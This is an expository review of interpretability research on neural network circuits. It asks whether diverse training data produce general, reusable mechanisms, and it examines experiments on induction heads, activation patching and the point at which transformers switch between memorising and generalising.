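# Reusable circuits from diverse training data, and the role of redundancy in later specialisation

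## What a circuit is and what the hypothesis claims

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure called gradient descent sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations, which are the intermediate numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next, change from one input to another.

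Companies train large language models in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge and varied body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on narrower data, such as medical questions or legal contracts, and usually needs only a small fraction of the data and computing time used in pretraining.

One explanation for this has two parts. First, large and varied training data lead a network to learn general internal mechanisms, which it then uses for many tasks. Second, large networks have more capacity than they need, so a little extra training can specialise a general-purpose network. Both parts are about what happens inside the network, so a test score cannot show whether either is true.

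### Inside a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers. For each token of its input, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every layer reads from it and writes back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write layer $\ell$ as

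$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition.

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between tokens by reading from the residual stream at one position and writing to it at another. The head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each token it can read, then reads mostly from the positions whose keys best match the query. Other weights determine what it copies. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) reads the stream at one position, transforms what it reads, and writes the result back at the same position. Attention heads and MLP blocks are the usual coarse units of analysis, and "component" will mean either one.

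Each head works on a narrow slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, while the whole stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can therefore easily write to separate slices and never interact. The architecture leaves room for separate machinery for every task, so if tasks share machinery, training has caused the sharing.

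### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. The simplest case is a single neuron that responds to one thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons of this kind in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One family responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each neuron in it responds to a different orientation. Another neuron in the network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this, which respond to several unrelated things, are common, and researchers call them polysemantic.

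The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it deliberately in a very small network. The network receives a list $x$ of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list $h = Wx$, and then tries to recover the original as

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

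where ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero. In one case there were five features of differing importance and only two dimensions to hold them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, the network squeezed extra features in at angles that were no longer perpendicular. The price is interference, because one active feature then looks like a faint trace of its neighbours. Rarely active features seldom collide, though, and the ReLU can filter out small amounts of noise, so the bargain pays.

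Something similar seems to happen in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues traced a neuron that cleanly detects cars and found that the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network can still recover both features as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The evidence is weaker for large language models, where Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. They also note that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

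Superposition complicates both parts of the explanation for why fine-tuning needs little training. Two tasks can activate the same neuron without sharing any computation, as in the example of dogs and cars. Counting unused neurons is also an unreliable way to judge spare capacity, since a layer with every neuron in use may still have room for another rare feature.

### Finding a circuit: ablation and patching

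A circuit is a small part of a network's computation that is causally responsible for a particular behaviour. Formally, it is a subgraph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the paths along which information flows between them. Causal responsibility is the most important part of this definition, and researchers establish it by interfering with the network.

Given the unfinished sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". If an attention head in a late layer appears to be copying the name across, the crudest test is ablation, which means setting the head's output to zero, running the sentence again and checking whether the model still prefers "Mary". If it no longer does, the head mattered. But the rest of the network may never receive zeros in normal operation, so the damage can come from the unfamiliar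 input as well as from the missing information. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting models that score answers, gives this warning about zero ablation.

Activation patching avoids most of this by using a realistic activation instead of zeros. It needs a second, corrupted prompt that differs from the clean one in one way. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) changes "John gave" to "Mary gave" in the same sentence, so the right answer becomes John. The procedure is as follows.

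1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, but at one chosen component overwrite the activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the answer moves back towards Mary.

Mary's lead is the model's score for Mary minus its score for John. Write it as $a$ on the clean prompt, $b$ on the corrupted prompt and $p$ after patching. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which applies patching to the task of counting letters in words, expresses the result as the share of the behaviour restored:

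$$\frac{p - b}{a - b}$$

In a made-up example, Mary's lead is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching a single component. Patching has restored 6 of the 8 points lost, so the share is three quarters.

Denoising means copying clean activations into a corrupted run, and noising means copying corrupted activations into a clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that denoising finds activations that restore a behaviour, while noising finds activations whose corruption breaks it. The two methods can give different results. Suppose two heads each copy "Mary" and either is enough to produce the answer. Noising one head changes little because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the answer. A researcher who used only noising might conclude that neither head matters. One would expect to find such redundancy in a network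 with spare capacity.

The circuit an experimenter finds also depends partly on how they corrupt the prompt and score the outcome. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested models of up to six billion weights and found that changing these choices could change the interpretation of the results.

Researchers test a whole circuit at once by corrupting everything outside it. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is faithful. The test is demanding because circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's edges.

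### The induction head, a general mechanism

One of the best-studied circuits in language models continues patterns from earlier in the text. After A B … A, it raises the probability that B comes next. The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers, and the later one is called the induction head.

In the string "red fox ran red", with one token per word, a previous-token head in the earlier layer copies the identity of each token into the position after it. The residual stream at position 2 then holds "fox" and, in another subspace, the information that the previous token was "red". At position 4, where the current token is "red", the induction head's query matches keys that encode "preceded by red". The head therefore attends to position 2, reads the token there and raises the score for "fox" as the next word.

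The trick lies in a shift by one place. Write $e(x)$ for the vector that represents token $x$, and $W$ for a matrix that gives a large value when two tokens are the same. The attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$ then depends on

$$e(x_i)^\top\, W\, e(x_{j-1})$$

The second head compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$, so it attends to the token that followed the current one last time. The circuit needs two layers because the first head must write its mark before the second can read it. In their work on transformer circuits, Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models, which behaved more like lookup tables of which tokens tend to follow which pairs of earlier tokens.

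From here on, "general mechanism" means a circuit that works on cases never seen in training because it computes a rule rather than recalling stored cases. The induction rule, for example, works whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this on repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics about English could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

One induction head may also serve several tasks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argue in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that in large models the same heads also complete looser patterns, in which A and B only resemble the earlier tokens. Such a head could translate word by word by finding the current word's counterpart in the source text and translating the word that came after it. They show examples of heads doing this but could not prove the mechanism in general.

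The larger thesis of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* is that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the way a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. The study analysed 34 transformers and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same window. The paper grades its evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLP blocks, but only correlational for large models.

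### Reuse within a network and similarity between networks

Induction heads appear in many separately trained models, which shows that networks resemble one another. Reuse is a different property, in which the same circuit, or part of it, plays the same causal role in more than one task within one network. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Olah and colleagues combined them when they proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", a claim they called universality. Their evidence, which they described as anecdotal, was that curve detectors and a few other simple features appeared in several image networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network.

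Barez and colleagues now distinguish two forms of universality. The weak form is that separately trained models learn the same algorithms, and circuits that recur across models and scales support this. The strong form is that the models' internal representations also converge, but the evidence for this is more fragile. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* bears on the weak form. It tracked circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

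Neither property implies the other. Ten networks could each contain a nearly identical circuit for greater-than comparisons and use it for nothing else, while one network could use a single circuit for a dozen tasks even if no other network had that circuit. Reuse is the property that matters for explaining efficient fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from one network and the only existing circuits it can use are the ones in that network.

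### Five claims

The two-part explanation is easier to test as five separate claims.

1. Diverse training data favour a general mechanism over memorised cases.
2. One network uses the same mechanism for several tasks.
3. This sharing grows with the size of the model and the breadth of its data.
4. Large networks have capacity to spare.
5. Shared circuits and spare capacity together make later specialisation cheap.

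The claims come from several literatures, and no single paper seems to contain them all. In 1997, Rich Caruana described multitask learning, which trains one network on several related tasks so that they can share an internal representation. *Neural Dataset Generality* (2016) makes an early version of the first claim, that a more general dataset offers a network a greater variety of basic structures to learn. The lottery ticket hypothesis of 2019 holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task alone, and in 2020 Olah and colleagues supplied the language of circuits. *Exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, combines these last two ideas, suggesting that some circuits happen to be useful before training starts and that gradient descent strengthens them.

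Two other texts come closer to the whole hypothesis. The essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a response to OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in May 2020, describes a large network as a collection of smaller sub-models. It argues that sub-models that memorise learn fastest, but they would have to become enormous to fit a large and varied dataset, so sub-models that encode the actual rule overtake them. This argument concerns what pretraining produces, and it would take a further step to conclude that the network can then be specialised with little further training.

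*Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) also takes that step, claiming that networks with very many weights, trained on plentiful natural data, develop mechanisms that let them do well on new tasks or learn them faster. Its examples include game-playing agents that trained on billions of tasks and then learned unfamiliar ones about as efficiently as people do. But these results only describe behaviour, and a network could transfer this well by holding a great many separate circuits, one of which happens to suit the new task.

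Each of the five claims can hold while the next one fails.

**General mechanisms without reuse.** One argument for general mechanisms comes from how gradient descent works. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, considers a network that must memorise two input–output pairs, using either a separate attention head for each or a single head for both. Every training example that a circuit gets right strengthens it, so the single head would get twice as much reinforcement as either separate head and would recover better when other examples weaken it. Pope had not tested this idea, and by "general" he meant only that a circuit gives correct predictions on many training examples. Both arrangements would fail on new inputs.

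In a reply to the post, Rohin Shah agreed that shallow circuits probably merge into more general ones in most networks. He doubted that this explained the arithmetic experiments Pope had cited, in which a network memorises first and much later begins to solve unseen cases. He thought the network might have to jump straight from memorising to the true rule in those experiments. A forum post titled *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* starts from much the same place as Pope's post but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its author expects gradient descent to produce shallow circuits tied to particular tasks, because it adjusts each weight to do better on individual examples and averages the adjustments.

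Even if Pope is right, a network might learn a general rule twice. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) tested this by identifying which weights a network needs for each function it performs. In some set-ups two functions used the same inputs and outputs, and in others they had separate ones. Whether the functions shared weights depended mostly on whether they shared inputs and outputs, and much less on how similar the tasks were. A network can therefore hold two fully general copies of addition without reusing either one.

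Circuit reuse might not grow with model size or data diversity. Small networks may share circuits only because their capacity is limited. A larger network could then use a separate circuit for each task, and the overlap would shrink. Broader data could also reduce the overlap if the added tasks have little in common with the old ones. Most circuit studies examine one model of one size, so finding a shared circuit there doesn't show whether reuse grows.

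Circuit reuse could increase because a network has no spare capacity. Broader training data bring more features and tasks, and if there are too many for the available weights, tasks would have to share them. However, there is some evidence that networks do have spare capacity. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) reviews a 2023 finding by Nanda and colleagues that keeping only random subsets of the neurons in the middle layers of pretrained networks hardly reduced accuracy on later tasks. This shows that many neurons carry overlapping information, but not that they are available for new functions.

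Spare capacity does not by itself make specialisation easy, because the network still has to learn the new circuits. Sharing can also make specialisation harder, because changing a circuit that five tasks rely on affects all five. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* gives this as a reason to want separate modules, since the weights behind one function could then be changed without affecting the others.

Even without spare capacity, specialisation might be easy because the pretrained network could already do most of the task. Barez and colleagues take this view of models that researchers fine-tune to explain another model's activations. These models usually work better when they start as copies of the model they explain, which suggests that fine-tuning brings out an existing ability.

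*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports experiments on artificial tasks built from small subtasks, including a composite task that combines four of them. Networks learned the composite task much faster and more reliably when the training data also contained the simple subtasks than when they saw the composite alone. This benefit came during the broad training, so it isn't evidence that broad training helps a network specialise afterwards, though it is easily mistaken for it. It is also unclear how far the effect extends to real tasks, since the paper acknowledges that in many domains a narrow model trained only on data from its own domain works.

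## How many training tasks it takes before a network learns a general method

The claim that diverse data favour a general mechanism over memorised cases is easiest to test when diversity is measured by a single number, such as the number of training tasks. An experimenter invents a family of similar tasks, trains a small transformer on a fixed set of them, and tests it on new tasks from the same family. A network that has only memorised its training tasks will fail on the new ones. Repeating the experiment with ten, a thousand and a hundred thousand training tasks shows whether the network stops memorising once there are enough of them.

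### Regression with a fixed set of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment with linear regression. Each task was a list $w$ of eight numbers. The network received up to 16 examples, each with a random list of inputs $x$ and a target $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$, and had to predict the next target. The examples did not include $w$, so the network had to infer it from them without changing its weights. During training, every $w$ came from a fixed set of $M$ lists, but the inputs and noise were new each time.

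Two ideal methods serve as yardsticks. The memorising method stores all $M$ lists, checks how well each explains the examples so far, and takes an average in which the better-fitting lists count for more:

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. No method does better on the training tasks. The general method is ridge regression, which estimates $w$ from the examples alone:

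$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where $X$ and $y$ hold the inputs and targets seen so far. It works as well on a new task as on an old one. On the training tasks it does worse than the memorising method, because it makes no use of the fact that only $M$ answers are possible.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network performed like the memorising method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression. To see which method it was approaching, Raventós and colleagues gave it more examples of each task without adding any tasks. The extra examples encouraged memorising until the number of tasks reached a threshold somewhere between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ (16,384 and 32,768), beyond which they brought the network closer to ridge regression. This happened even though the network had by then seen each task thousands of times and memorising would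 still have given a lower training error.

A network that stored its training lists imprecisely could look much like one that had learned a general method, because it would also cover some of the space between the lists. Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring the lists stored by the memorising method, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The trained network still outperformed this blurred version.

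The training tasks also did not have to fill the space of possible tasks. That space grows exponentially with the length of $w$, but the threshold only roughly doubled each time the length doubled, from about $2^{14}$ at length 8 to $2^{15}$ at 16 and $2^{16}$ at 32. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds that larger inputs require more tasks. In its model, test error rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

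All of this concerns what a network predicts. To say that diversity produced a general mechanism, someone has to find the circuit.

### Four ways to predict the next state

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, did this for a task with simpler inputs. A Markov chain moves between states, and the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. A table of these chances, the transition matrix, defines the chain. Gibson and colleagues drew $K$ random chains over ten states and trained a transformer to predict the next state in sequences of up to 256 states, each generated by one of the chains. The network had two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP block, and a 64-dimensional residual stream.

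In this task, the network can generalise, by counting what has happened in the text so far, or memorise, by identifying which training chain produced the text and using that chain's stored table. In either case it can rely on how often single states occur or on how often one state follows another. This gives four strategies, which the paper calls 1-Gen, 2-Gen, 1-Mem and 2-Mem.

A made-up example with two states, A and B, and two training chains shows how they differ. One chain switches state 90% of the time, and the other stays in the same state 90% of the time. The task is to estimate how likely B is to come next after the text A B A B A B A.

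| Strategy | What it does | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Counts how often B has occurred: $(3+1)/(7+2)$ | 0.44 |
| 2-Gen | Counts how often B has followed A: $(3+1)/(3+2)$ | 0.80 |
| 1-Mem | Identifies the chain from the shares of A and B | 0.50 |
| 2-Mem | Identifies the chain from the transitions | 0.90 |

Adding 1 to the numerator and 2, the number of states, to the denominator keeps the counting strategies from making overconfident predictions on short texts. 1-Mem can't distinguish the chains here because both spend half their time in each state, so it weights them equally and averages 0.9 and 0.1. 2-Mem uses the transitions between states, which here include six switches in a row. The switching chain is $0.9^6/0.1^6$, or about 530,000, times more likely to have produced them, so 2-Mem takes its answer from that chain's table.

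Suppose the text comes from a new chain that switches 60% of the time. As the text gets longer, 2-Gen correctly settles on 0.6, but 2-Mem settles on 0.9 because the switching chain is the closer of its two chains.

On training chains, though, 2-Mem is the better strategy, because recognising a familiar chain takes less text than measuring an unfamiliar one. Gibson and colleagues calculated that with 128 chains the ideal 2-Mem predictor is close to its best after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needs about 10,000 to become comparable. The training texts had at most 256 states. The training objective by itself therefore favours memorising, so if the network generalises, something else must be preventing it from memorising.

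To see which strategy the network was using, they compared its predictions with those of the four ideal predictors, on both training chains and new ones. At almost every stage of training and for almost every $K$, the network's predictions were close to those of one of the four. It always began with 1-Gen, then moved to 1-Mem and gradually to 2-Mem when trained on few chains, or switched abruptly to 2-Gen when trained on many.

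### The circuit behind each strategy

Gibson and colleagues treated the transformer as 23 connections between its parts and recorded the signal on each one for 512 texts. They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over the texts and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections with the largest effect formed a draft circuit. They then tested whether the draft was faithful by ablating all the other connections together, and tried adding single connections to the draft and removing them from it.

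The 1-Gen circuit uses only the first layer. The attention head attends almost evenly to the text, effectively averaging the states, and the MLP block turns the resulting frequencies into a prediction. The circuit barely uses the current state. 1-Mem starts from the same average, but both MLP blocks then combine it with the current state to retrieve a stored transition table.

2-Gen uses a version of the induction circuit in which the second head averages over the tokens that followed every earlier occurrence of the current token. If B has followed A three times and C has followed it once, the average is three parts B to one part C. This mechanism is general because the counting works for any transition table.

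The 2-Mem circuit begins in the same way, with the first head looking at the previous state, but the second head no longer searches for matches. The first MLP block converts each pair of neighbouring states into a code $\lambda$, and the second head averages these codes over the text:

$$v = \frac{\lambda(s_1, s_2) + \lambda(s_2, s_3) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n-1}, \qquad \text{prediction} = D(v, s_n)$$

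The average $v$ is a task vector, a summary that identifies the chain. The second MLP block, $D$, uses the task vector and the current state $s_n$ to make the prediction. The first layer's MLP block is essential because if the code for a pair were just the sum of the codes for its two states, averaging would keep only the frequencies of single states and lose the information about which state followed which.

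Activation patching supported this reading. Gibson and colleagues ran the network on a text from one chain and replaced its task vector with one from another chain's text. The network then predicted from the first text's current state but used the second chain's transition probabilities.

The circuit diagram for 2-Mem comes from a network trained on 32 chains. In networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, the same few connections no longer reproduced the behaviour well, and adding one more connection helped only a little. Patching the task vector still worked, so that part of the account seems to hold, but the full circuit is more complicated than the diagram.

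### Below about 94 chains, memorising wins a race

The induction circuit starts to appear at a sharp threshold of about 94 chains, which Gibson and colleagues call $K_1^*$. They trained 64 networks with different random seeds on 94 chains. Some formed the circuit early, and others had still not formed it after 50,000 training steps.

Their explanation is a race between two circuits that grow side by side in the same network, one for 2-Gen and one for 1-Mem. Suppose the network's prediction mixes the two:

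$$\hat\pi \approx \vartheta\,\hat\pi_{\text{2-Gen}} + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_{\text{1-Mem}}$$

Training shifts the weight $\vartheta$ towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. Each circuit's correction is also proportional to its share of the mixture, so the circuit that falls behind learns more slowly. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better.

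The number of chains matters because memorising takes longer with more chains, while the induction circuit takes about the same number of steps to form. A likely reason is that texts from every chain train the induction circuit, while each stored table is trained only by texts from its own chain. This is close to Pope's argument that a circuit which serves more training examples gets more reinforcement, and in this case the circuit that prevails does work on new inputs.

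If the threshold depends on how quickly each circuit is learned, changing the speed of either should move it. Gibson and colleagues first cut the learning rate of the previous-state attention, which the induction circuit needs, to a tenth of its normal value, and the threshold roughly doubled. In a separate experiment, they helped the memorising circuit by giving the second MLP block a label for the chain that produced each text, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The first result is stronger evidence for the role of speed because cutting the learning rate left the network's architecture, and therefore its capacity, unchanged, so a storage limit could not explain the higher threshold.

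### Above about 7,000 chains, storage seems to run out

With more than 94 chains but fewer than several thousand, the network learns the general circuit, 2-Gen, uses it for a while, and then gradually shifts to 2-Mem. Researchers call this transient generalisation. It happens because 2-Mem predicts the training chains better, so training continues to favour it after 2-Gen has formed. A network in this range that solves new chains may therefore fail on them after further training on the same data.

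The more chains there are, the longer the general phase lasts. Gibson and colleagues measured the time $\Delta\tau$ from the appearance of 2-Gen until the network did better on its training data than 2-Gen could. The times fitted a power law:

$$\Delta\tau \propto (K_2^* - K)^{-\gamma}, \qquad K_2^* \approx 7000,\quad \gamma \approx 2$$

If this is accurate, the general phase would last four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. With about 7,000, the network would stay general however long it trained.

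Gibson and colleagues suggest the reason is that the network cannot store that many chains. To check, they counted a chain as memorised if the network predicted it better than 2-Gen by at least a small margin. Beyond about 256 chains, the network memorised only some of them, and the share fell in a straight line as $K$ grew. Extending the line suggests that the network would memorise none at about 5,000 chains, reasonably close to the other estimate. Both figures are extrapolations, and Gibson and colleagues offer the upper threshold as a hypothesis. A network that looks settled might still begin to memorise with longer training.

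They also built a stripped-down network, with only the parts that 2-Mem needs, to find out what limits the number of chains it can store. Making the encoder deeper barely changed the limit. Adding a second hidden layer to the decoder, the block that turns a task vector into transition probabilities, raised it from around a hundred chains to between a thousand and ten thousand. Lengthening the task vector also raised the limit, roughly exponentially as long as the vector had fewer than 100 entries, the number in a ten-state transition table.

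The stripped-down network could not form an induction head, but it could still learn to generalise. When there were very many chains and the task vector was long enough to hold a whole transition table, the decoder read the text's own statistics from the vector and approximated 2-Gen. With few chains, the same architecture used the vector to recognise stored chains, even when the vector was long enough to hold a transition table. So diversity can change what the same components compute, as well as which circuit comes to dominate.

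An early general phase that later gives way to specialisation also occurs outside Markov chains. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives it for a model of documents generated from a mixture of topics. Above a threshold of diversity, the general solution comes first, and it lasts longer the more topics there are before a specialised solution replaces it.

### Whether memorisation ever stops growing

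Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute the conclusion by Raventós and colleagues that, beyond a threshold number of training tasks, further training only makes a network more general. They trained transformers on regression, classification and estimating the mix of balls in an urn, and found the same movement between memorising and generalising in all three.

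The disagreement arises partly because the two groups measured different things. Raventós and colleagues relied on the distance between the network's predictions and those of ridge regression, which kept shrinking. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured the distance to the memorising method and found that it shrank faster. Suppose the two methods are 4 units apart. Early on, the network is 2 units from ridge regression and 5 from memorising. Later, it is 1.5 units from ridge regression and 3.5 from memorising. It is now closer to both, but on the scale that Wurgaft and colleagues use, where 0 is the general method and 1 the memorising one, it has moved from 0.125 to 0.25, towards memorising.

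They saw this drift with 256 and 512 regression tasks, in networks that kept generalising throughout the run. They call it a refutation, but I would not, because those task counts are far below the 16,384 at which the other threshold begins, and the noise and training length also differed. It does establish that a network can look stable by one measure while memorisation is still increasing.

 The account that Wurgaft and colleagues give instead has no fixed threshold. It treats training as a contest between how well each method fits the data and how complicated it is. With $t$ for the number of training steps, the odds of memorising over generalising are

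$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorise})}{P(\text{generalise})} = \gamma\, t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \big(c_M^{\,\beta} - c_G^{\,\beta}\big)\log 2$$

$\Delta L$ is how much better the memorising method fits the training data. $c_M$ and $c_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and general methods, estimated by compressing the code and data each needs. The memorising method must store its list of tasks, so $c_M$ grows with the number of tasks. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The $\Delta L$ term grows with $t$, so the network eventually switches to memorising. The time before this switch grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

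With only three fitted constants ($\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$), the formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression, where 1 is perfect. It does less well on the question in dispute, because it does not predict that the drift towards memorising tended to level off before it was complete in runs with a constant learning rate.

The formula allows generalisation to last forever only if $\Delta L$ shrinks to zero, so that memorising no longer has an advantage. Gibson and colleagues argue instead that memorising would still help, but the network lacks the capacity for it. For their Markov chains, the ideal 2-Mem predictor kept its advantage over 2-Gen across a broad range of $K$, which favours their explanation in that case.

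### Larger networks may need more tasks

If limited storage keeps a network general, then more storage should let it memorise. In the stripped-down network, the shallower decoder would gain nothing by trying to memorise a set of 500 chains, but the deeper one could memorise them usefully. The hypothesis treats large networks and varied data as working together, but here a larger network would weaken the pressure that varied data puts on it to learn a general method.

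Raventós and colleagues found that a network with four layers and a width of 64 needed somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 training tasks to learn a general method. This threshold was about an eighth of the one for their standard network, which had twice as many layers and twice the width. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold. Widening the standard network made no difference, and they suggest that it was already large enough for capacity not to matter. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

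Wurgaft and colleagues also found that networks with wider MLP blocks memorised at task counts where narrower ones generalised, and that the fitted penalty on complexity, $\beta$, fell exponentially with width.

One counterexample is *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), which measured diversity by how widely the training tasks were spread over a sphere rather than by their number. Networks with two, three and ten layers all began to handle distant tasks once the training region extended about 120 degrees from its centre. Storage may matter less in that setting, since even a small region of a sphere contains infinitely many tasks.

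The number of training tasks is an imperfect measure of how well a network will generalise. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simplified transformer that adding training tasks can increase the error on new tasks if the two sets are poorly matched.

These experiments don't establish how the race threshold of 94 chains depends on network size. A larger network might learn both circuits faster, and the outcome would depend on which one sped up more. The networks are also tiny by the standards of language models. The largest that Raventós and colleagues describe has 12 layers and a 256-dimensional stream. They also point out that nobody has a clear way to divide text into tasks and count them, so it isn't possible to tell whether a given language model is above or below a threshold. Their results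 do suggest that the amount of data is no substitute for its variety, because below the threshold, more examples of the same tasks made the network worse at new ones.

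## Which kinds of diversity matter

"Diversity" can mean that a dataset has more training tasks, more examples, more rules, a larger vocabulary, or tasks that differ more from one another. It can also mean fewer shortcuts, which are cues that let a network get the answer without using the rule. These properties usually change together as a dataset grows, so researchers need to vary them separately to find out which of them leads a network to a general mechanism.

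### A rule over arbitrary tokens

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied four kinds of diversity within one task. Their networks read five tokens and predict the sixth. The first three tokens illustrate a rule, either ABA or ABB, and the next two begin a second example of the same rule. After "cat sun cat pen oak" the answer is "pen", because the first example has the form ABA. After "cat sun sun pen oak" the answer is "oak". Each prompt uses a fresh draw of arbitrary tokens, so in the basic version the choice of tokens is unrelated to the rule.

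The main networks were transformers the size of GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and about 86 million weights. To find where such a network computes the rule, Li and Webb patched activations between prompts that followed different rules but had the same third token. Any change in the answer then had to come from the token's role, A or B, not the token itself. Patching three attention heads early in the network changed the answer in this way. From the third token, these heads attend to the earlier token that matches it, which is the first token under ABA and the second under ABB. Their outputs are similar for all prompts that share a rule, even when the tokens differ. Li and Webb call them symbol abstraction heads.

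Later layers apply the rule by keeping the two query tokens in separate subspaces of the residual stream and rotating these subspaces under one rule but not the other, so that the correct token ends up where the network reads its answer. Pretrained language models also have symbol abstraction heads, but they apply the rule with additional attention heads, so the small networks reproduce only part of their mechanism.

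To measure how far a network relies on abstract roles, Li and Webb averaged the activation at the third token over many ABA prompts, giving $\hat e_A$, and over many ABB prompts, giving $\hat e_B$. On a new ABA prompt they changed the activation $z$ at that position, in every layer, to

$$z - \hat e_A + \hat e_B$$

The tokens stay the same. If the network represents the role separately from the tokens, it should now answer as though the rule were ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which it does.

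### Four ways to vary one task

| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with low diversity | Flip rate with high diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | near 0% when all are tied | 98% when none are |

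With only 200 examples, the networks memorised the training data and failed on new prompts. The other results are more surprising because the networks generalised. A vocabulary of 100 allows about 188 million prompts, and the networks trained on 2 million, so nearly every test prompt was new. They still reached 95% accuracy, but the flip rate Li and Webb measured at that point in training was only 5%. A network can evidently handle new combinations of familiar tokens without representing roles independently of those tokens. Li and Webb attribute this to a solution based on simple token statistics.

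The comparison between 2 and 10 rules also changes the length of the patterns, from three tokens to five (as in ABCBA). The longer examples may account for some of the rise from 5% to 95%.

Tying tokens to roles is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the number of rules. In the extreme case, half the vocabulary appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B, so the third token's identity revealed the rule. Accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its maximum however many tokens were tied. But when Li and Webb swapped the two halves at test time, networks with 100 tokens, all of them tied, could no longer solve the task. The flip rates for this experiment come from the same swapped prompts, so they are not independent evidence of the failure.

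Enlarging the vocabulary to 10,000 tokens enabled the networks to solve the swapped prompts even when every training token had been tied to a role. Learning 10,000 separate associations presumably takes longer than learning one rule. If so, this result is much like the competition that Gibson and colleagues found between memorising chains and counting transitions.

Long training can also make up for low diversity. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off. In the table, the tied-token experiment has a flip rate of 98% with no tied tokens, rather than 5%, even though its training curves are for a vocabulary of 100. A measurement taken later in training would explain the difference, as might the larger training set of 5 million prompts.

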